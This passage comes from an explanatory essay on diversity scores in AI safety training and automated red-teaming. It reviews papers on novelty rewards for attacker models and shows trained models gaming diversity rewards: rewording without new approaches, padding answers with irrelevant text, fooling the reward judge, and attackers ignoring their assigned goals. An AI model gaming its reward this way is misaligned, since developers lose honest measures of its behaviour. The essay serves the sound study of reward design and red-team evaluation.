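Safety training also has to balance two errors, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Suppose a developer has 100 harmful prompts whose embeddings are at right angles to one another, so their Vendi score is 100. Adding 100 more unrelated harmful prompts would raise the score to 200. Adding a harmless counterpart to each original prompt, with a similarity of 0.98 to the harmful version, would raise it only to about 106, yet it is the counterparts that would teach the model where to stop refusing.

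Gradients might handle this case better, because the desired responses to a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart are so different. They could also detect a refusal set in which every response follows one template. But a model that already refuses most harmful requests will have very small gradients on those examples. Because G-Vendi rescales all gradients to the same length, its score could then reflect minor wording differences that would barely affect training. Evidence from mathematics cannot show whether this happens.

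A direct test would keep the size of the alignment set and the method of writing responses fixed, and vary one kind of diversity at a time. The four refusal datasets in the first section offer a useful design because they share the same prompts and differ only in their refusals. After training, the developer would measure harmful compliance under unfamiliar attacks, refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and behaviour on a separate audit. Twenty such datasets would give only a rough estimate of how strongly a diversity score correlates with each outcome. An observed correlation of 0.75 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.90.

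## What happens when a diversity score becomes a training reward?

A diversity score can rank existing datasets well and still fail as a training reward, because training pushes a model toward whatever change raises the score most easily. In datasets that nobody has optimised for the score, more ideas usually bring more varied wording, so a score that responds mainly to wording can also track ideas. A model trained on that score can learn to vary its wording without adding ideas.

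In the invented example from the section on human judgment, completely rewording a solution produced three times as much distance as changing its approach. A reward based on distance would therefore be three times as large for rewording, which is usually also easier. Adding text or switching to another subject can also increase the reward. Selecting data by score, as in the NovelSum experiment, carries less of this risk because the selected texts come from a fixed pool, whereas a model that writes new text can produce whatever raises the score.

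### Novelty rewards for attackers

An attacker model rewarded only for success tends to narrow, as Tava found, so researchers have added rewards for novelty. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, combined a reward for toxic responses from the target model with two novelty terms. One penalised word sequences that the attacker had used before. The other was

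novelty of prompt x = −Σ cos(x, x′), over all earlier prompts x′

Hong and colleagues then scored the successful prompts by the same two kinds of measure that training had rewarded, word overlap and embedding distance. Their attacker was more diverse on both than attackers trained by other reinforcement learning methods, and it succeeded about as often or more often. Training therefore raised the scores it rewarded. They also conclude that the attacker covered more of the prompts that can cause failures, but their main comparison has no separate measure of coverage. They point out that a small set of dissimilar prompts can be diverse without covering all the effective ones.

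The design is still in use. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) penalises an attacker for word overlap and cosine similarity with its earlier successful prompts.

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a weakness in the cosine term, which it describes as an average over the whole history of prompts. Suppose an unusual prompt has an average similarity of 0.1 to 10,000 earlier ones. If the attacker repeats it 100 times, the average rises only to 0.109, so the next copy earns almost as much as the first. *DiveR-CT* instead uses the negative of the average similarity to the 16 nearest earlier prompts. After 16 copies, another copy earns the lowest possible novelty reward.

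Their evaluation used mean cosine distance and the Vendi score, both closely related to the reward. With about 87% of attacks succeeding under either method, the new reward gave a mean distance of 0.378, compared with 0.360 for the curiosity reward. They also tested a version of their method that compared each prompt with the whole history. This version had a higher mean distance than the nearest-neighbour version (0.411 against 0.391) but did worse on the other three diversity scores. A score usually does look best when it is the one being optimised, although these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

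Zhao and colleagues' method gets better support from a test that didn't use a diversity score. They paired successful attacks with refusals, fine-tuned the target model on these pairs, and tested it on three other sets of attacks. The model trained on their attacker's prompts was more robust than the one trained on the curiosity attacker's prompts. However, the target was a small GPT-2 model, and the two sets of prompts may have differed in more than diversity.

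### Rewards for style and for categories

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to reward new tactics instead of new subjects. Their attacker gets a goal and writes a sequence of attacks. For every attack after the first, the reward is

reward = success × style diversity × length factor

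style diversity = 1 − highest style similarity to an earlier attack in the sequence

The method estimates style by removing the directions spanned by the attack goals' embeddings from each attack's embedding and using what remains. The length factor is meant to stop the attacker from raising its diversity by adding arbitrary text.

The table shows their results for attacks meant to elicit unsafe responses. Both diversity columns are based on cosine similarity. A general moderation model judged success, and a separate check measured whether the response met the goal given to the attacker.

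| Attacker's reward | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success | Goal met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Curiosity | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Goals, one attack at a time | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| Goals and overall diversity | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| Goals and style diversity | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

The last two attackers each did best on the score in their own reward, although the gap between 0.15 and 0.14 is well within the variation between runs. Beutel and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works as intended. But the last column shows that adding a diversity reward cut the share of attacks that met their goals from 15% to 3%, even though it raised both diversity scores. The attackers had largely ignored their assigned goals and produced whatever the moderation model would flag. A developer who looked only at diversity and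 success would probably have missed this.

The curiosity attacker had four times the overall diversity of the attacker rewarded only for success, but Beutel and colleagues found its attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye".

Wang and colleagues avoid embeddings in the reward altogether in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*. They assign the attacker one of the 154 combinations of risk category and attack style described earlier, and pay it

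reward = P(assigned category) × P(assigned style) × toxicity

where classifiers estimate all three quantities. The evaluation uses the same 154 cells. Coverage was 96% to 98% on three target models, compared with 74% to 80% for the strongest rival, which had no reward for filling cells. The second measure, the QD-Score, adds up the highest toxicity found in each cell.

Since the attacker might have learned to exploit one style classifier, Wang and colleagues relabeled the styles with a different language model. Their QD-Scores fell by 2% to 10%, but the rival's fell by 4% to 11%, and their lead grew on two of the three targets. This is good evidence that the attacker wasn't exploiting the style classifier. However, the model that supplied the reward still assigned the risk categories and toxicity scores, and the list of styles did not change. The attacker was trained to fill 154 cells, so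 it should fill them, and its success is weak evidence about attacks that fit none of them.

### More variation, fewer approaches

In the clearest test of a diversity reward, Lee and colleagues used mathematics problems, where they could count distinct approaches independently of the reward. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, for 100 steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, and three other versions added a reward for diversity. One was DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization), which Chen and colleagues propose in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. It rewards a group of responses for the volume their embeddings span, measured by the log-determinant.

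After training, Lee and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each of 150 problems and had GPT-5.2 group the correct ones by approach. The table shows the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 1.956 |
| Correctness only | 1.786 | 1.761 |
| Correctness and embedding diversity (DQO) | 1.853 | 1.508 |
| Correctness and varied wording | 1.519 | 1.524 |
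| Correctness and varied equations | 1.884 | 1.573 |

In the 7B model, the number of approaches fell by 23% with DQO and by 10% with ordinary training. In the 3B model, however, DQO did slightly better than ordinary training.

That small advantage is probably noise. Over three training runs of the 3B model, DQO averaged 1.690 and ordinary training 1.707, with standard deviations of 0.141 and 0.091. DQO also scored slightly lower when Claude Sonnet 5 grouped the solutions from the original 3B models. After 200 steps instead of 100, DQO scored higher again, at 1.587 against 1.450, but it solved fewer problems.

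The 7B result needs similar caution because it comes from one run per method. If 7B runs vary as much as 3B runs, the gap of 0.253 between DQO and ordinary training is only about 1.5 standard deviations. The other two diversity rewards also did worse than ordinary training at 7B, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although all three comparisons use the same ordinary-training run. There is strong evidence that these rewards failed to preserve the original range of approaches, but weaker evidence that they did more damage than ordinary training.

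Lee and colleagues also examined how the wording reward could raise its own score while approaches disappeared. The average distance between solutions has two parts:

average distance = s × (distance within approaches) + (1 − s) × (distance between approaches)

where s is the share of pairs that use the same approach. The score rises if solutions with the same approach drift apart in wording, even if no new approach appears. Between steps 25 and 100, this accounted for 80.6% of the increase. The analysis covers word overlap, not embeddings, but embedding distance has the same two parts and is also sensitive to paraphrase.

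The lost approaches had practical value. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues gave a 3B model 16 attempts at each problem and took the most common answer. Accuracy was 58.1% when all the attempts used one approach and 64.9% when they covered four.

### Rewarding a judge's count of approaches

If wording is the problem, the obvious remedy is to reward different approaches directly. Lee and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3.5-35B, group the correct solutions by approach during training. In their main version, each solution in a group of n received a bonus of 1/√n. The bonuses would total 2.83 for eight solutions that share one approach and 4 for eight split evenly between two, so this method favours a wider range of approaches.

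The table shows the number of approaches in the 3B model's solutions, as counted by the judge that supplied the reward and by GPT-5.2, which was not used in training.

| Training | Reward judge (Qwen) | Held-out judge (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| Correctness only | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| Correctness and judge's bonus | 1.657 | 1.426 |

The trained model lost 18% of its approaches by the reward judge's count and 38% by GPT-5.2's, which put it well below the model trained only on correctness. Models trained with two other versions of the bonus ended slightly above the correctness-only model by the reward judge's count, but below it by GPT-5.2's. The model had learned to write solutions that the reward judge counted as different approaches and GPT-5.2 counted as the same one.

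This gap is large compared with the variation between ordinary training runs, but the experiment covers only one small model, and a stronger judge might be harder to exploit. Still, a judge that groups ordinary solutions well can fail on solutions from a model trained to earn the judge's diversity bonus.

### The case for DQO

Chen and colleagues present much more favourable evidence for their method, and they did not rely on the score they optimised. They asked each trained model 100 times to recommend a city. The model trained without a diversity reward chose Tokyo 97 times. With mean pairwise distance as the reward, the model named four cities, but New Orleans and Asheville made up 85% of the answers. With DQO, it named eleven. The effective number of cities rose less steeply across the three models, from 1.1 to 3.0 to 4.6. But counting cities requires neither embeddings nor a judge, so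 this is real evidence of more varied answers.

The test also supports their argument that mean distance rewards a few widely separated clusters. The log-determinant they use in training, which adds 1 to every diagonal entry of the similarity matrix for stability, only partly fixes this. On a scale where four copies of one response score 0% and four unrelated responses score 100%, two unrelated pairs of copies score 67% with mean distance and 51% with the stabilised log-determinant. Adding 0.1 instead of 1 penalises copies more heavily, but it cut the quality score on one task from 6.56 to 3.44.

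On broader tasks, DQO increased the variety of word sequences. On GSM8K math problems, the best-of-ten score rose from 87.9 to 91.2, while the single-answer score barely changed. This suggests some of the added variety was useful.

In the human study, people compared four responses from each of two models on 18 prompts and rated which set was more diverse on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that DQO's was clearly more diverse. The average rating was 0.66, and DQO was ahead on 17 prompts and tied on the other. The average was 0.67 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Chen and colleagues describe the two sets of ratings as highly correlated, but the correlation calculated from their published figures is only 0.41. People and GPT-4o-mini both rated DQO's responses as more diverse overall, but they agreed much less on which prompts showed the largest difference.

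Both sets of findings could be correct. Chen and colleagues asked which responses were more diverse, without separating ideas from presentation, while Lee and colleagues counted only mathematical approaches. GPT-4o-mini's explanations suggest that presentation mattered. It cited different opening phrases and more varied steps for GSM8K, and formatting and lists for general instructions.

How correctness is rewarded may matter too. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, the model solved the problem and then added irrelevant text to increase its diversity. When they reduced the diversity reward for responses unlike the prompt, the model added a second problem on a similar subject. They solved this by using a reward model that scores the entire response. Lee and colleagues describe their setting as training with verifiable rewards, which usually means checking only the final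 answer, so that setting may have been unusually hard for DQO.

### A held-out measure of a different kind

A developer who trains on a diversity score needs at least one measure of diversity that is not part of the reward. A second embedding model is a weak choice because it may respond to the same changes in wording. Better choices from these experiments include counting the different approaches the attacks use, checking whether attacks meet their goals, and fine-tuning a model on the attacks to see whether it resists others. When the reward comes from a judge, a second judge is useful, as the results with GPT-5.2 showed, but it could still share some of the first judge's mistakes.

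The developer should choose this held-out measure before training and record it at several checkpoints, along with the rewarded score and response quality. The change in each measure is more informative than its level, since two measures can give different scores even before training. If the rewarded score holds steady while the held-out one falls, the model is probably exploiting the reward. Using the held-out measure to pick the best checkpoint would also make it a target, though a weaker one, so the final test needs new prompts and preferably human readers.

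Those readers can label random pairs of outputs as expressing the same idea or different ideas. They would need to label about 385 independent pairs from before training and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in same-idea pairs from 50% to 60%.
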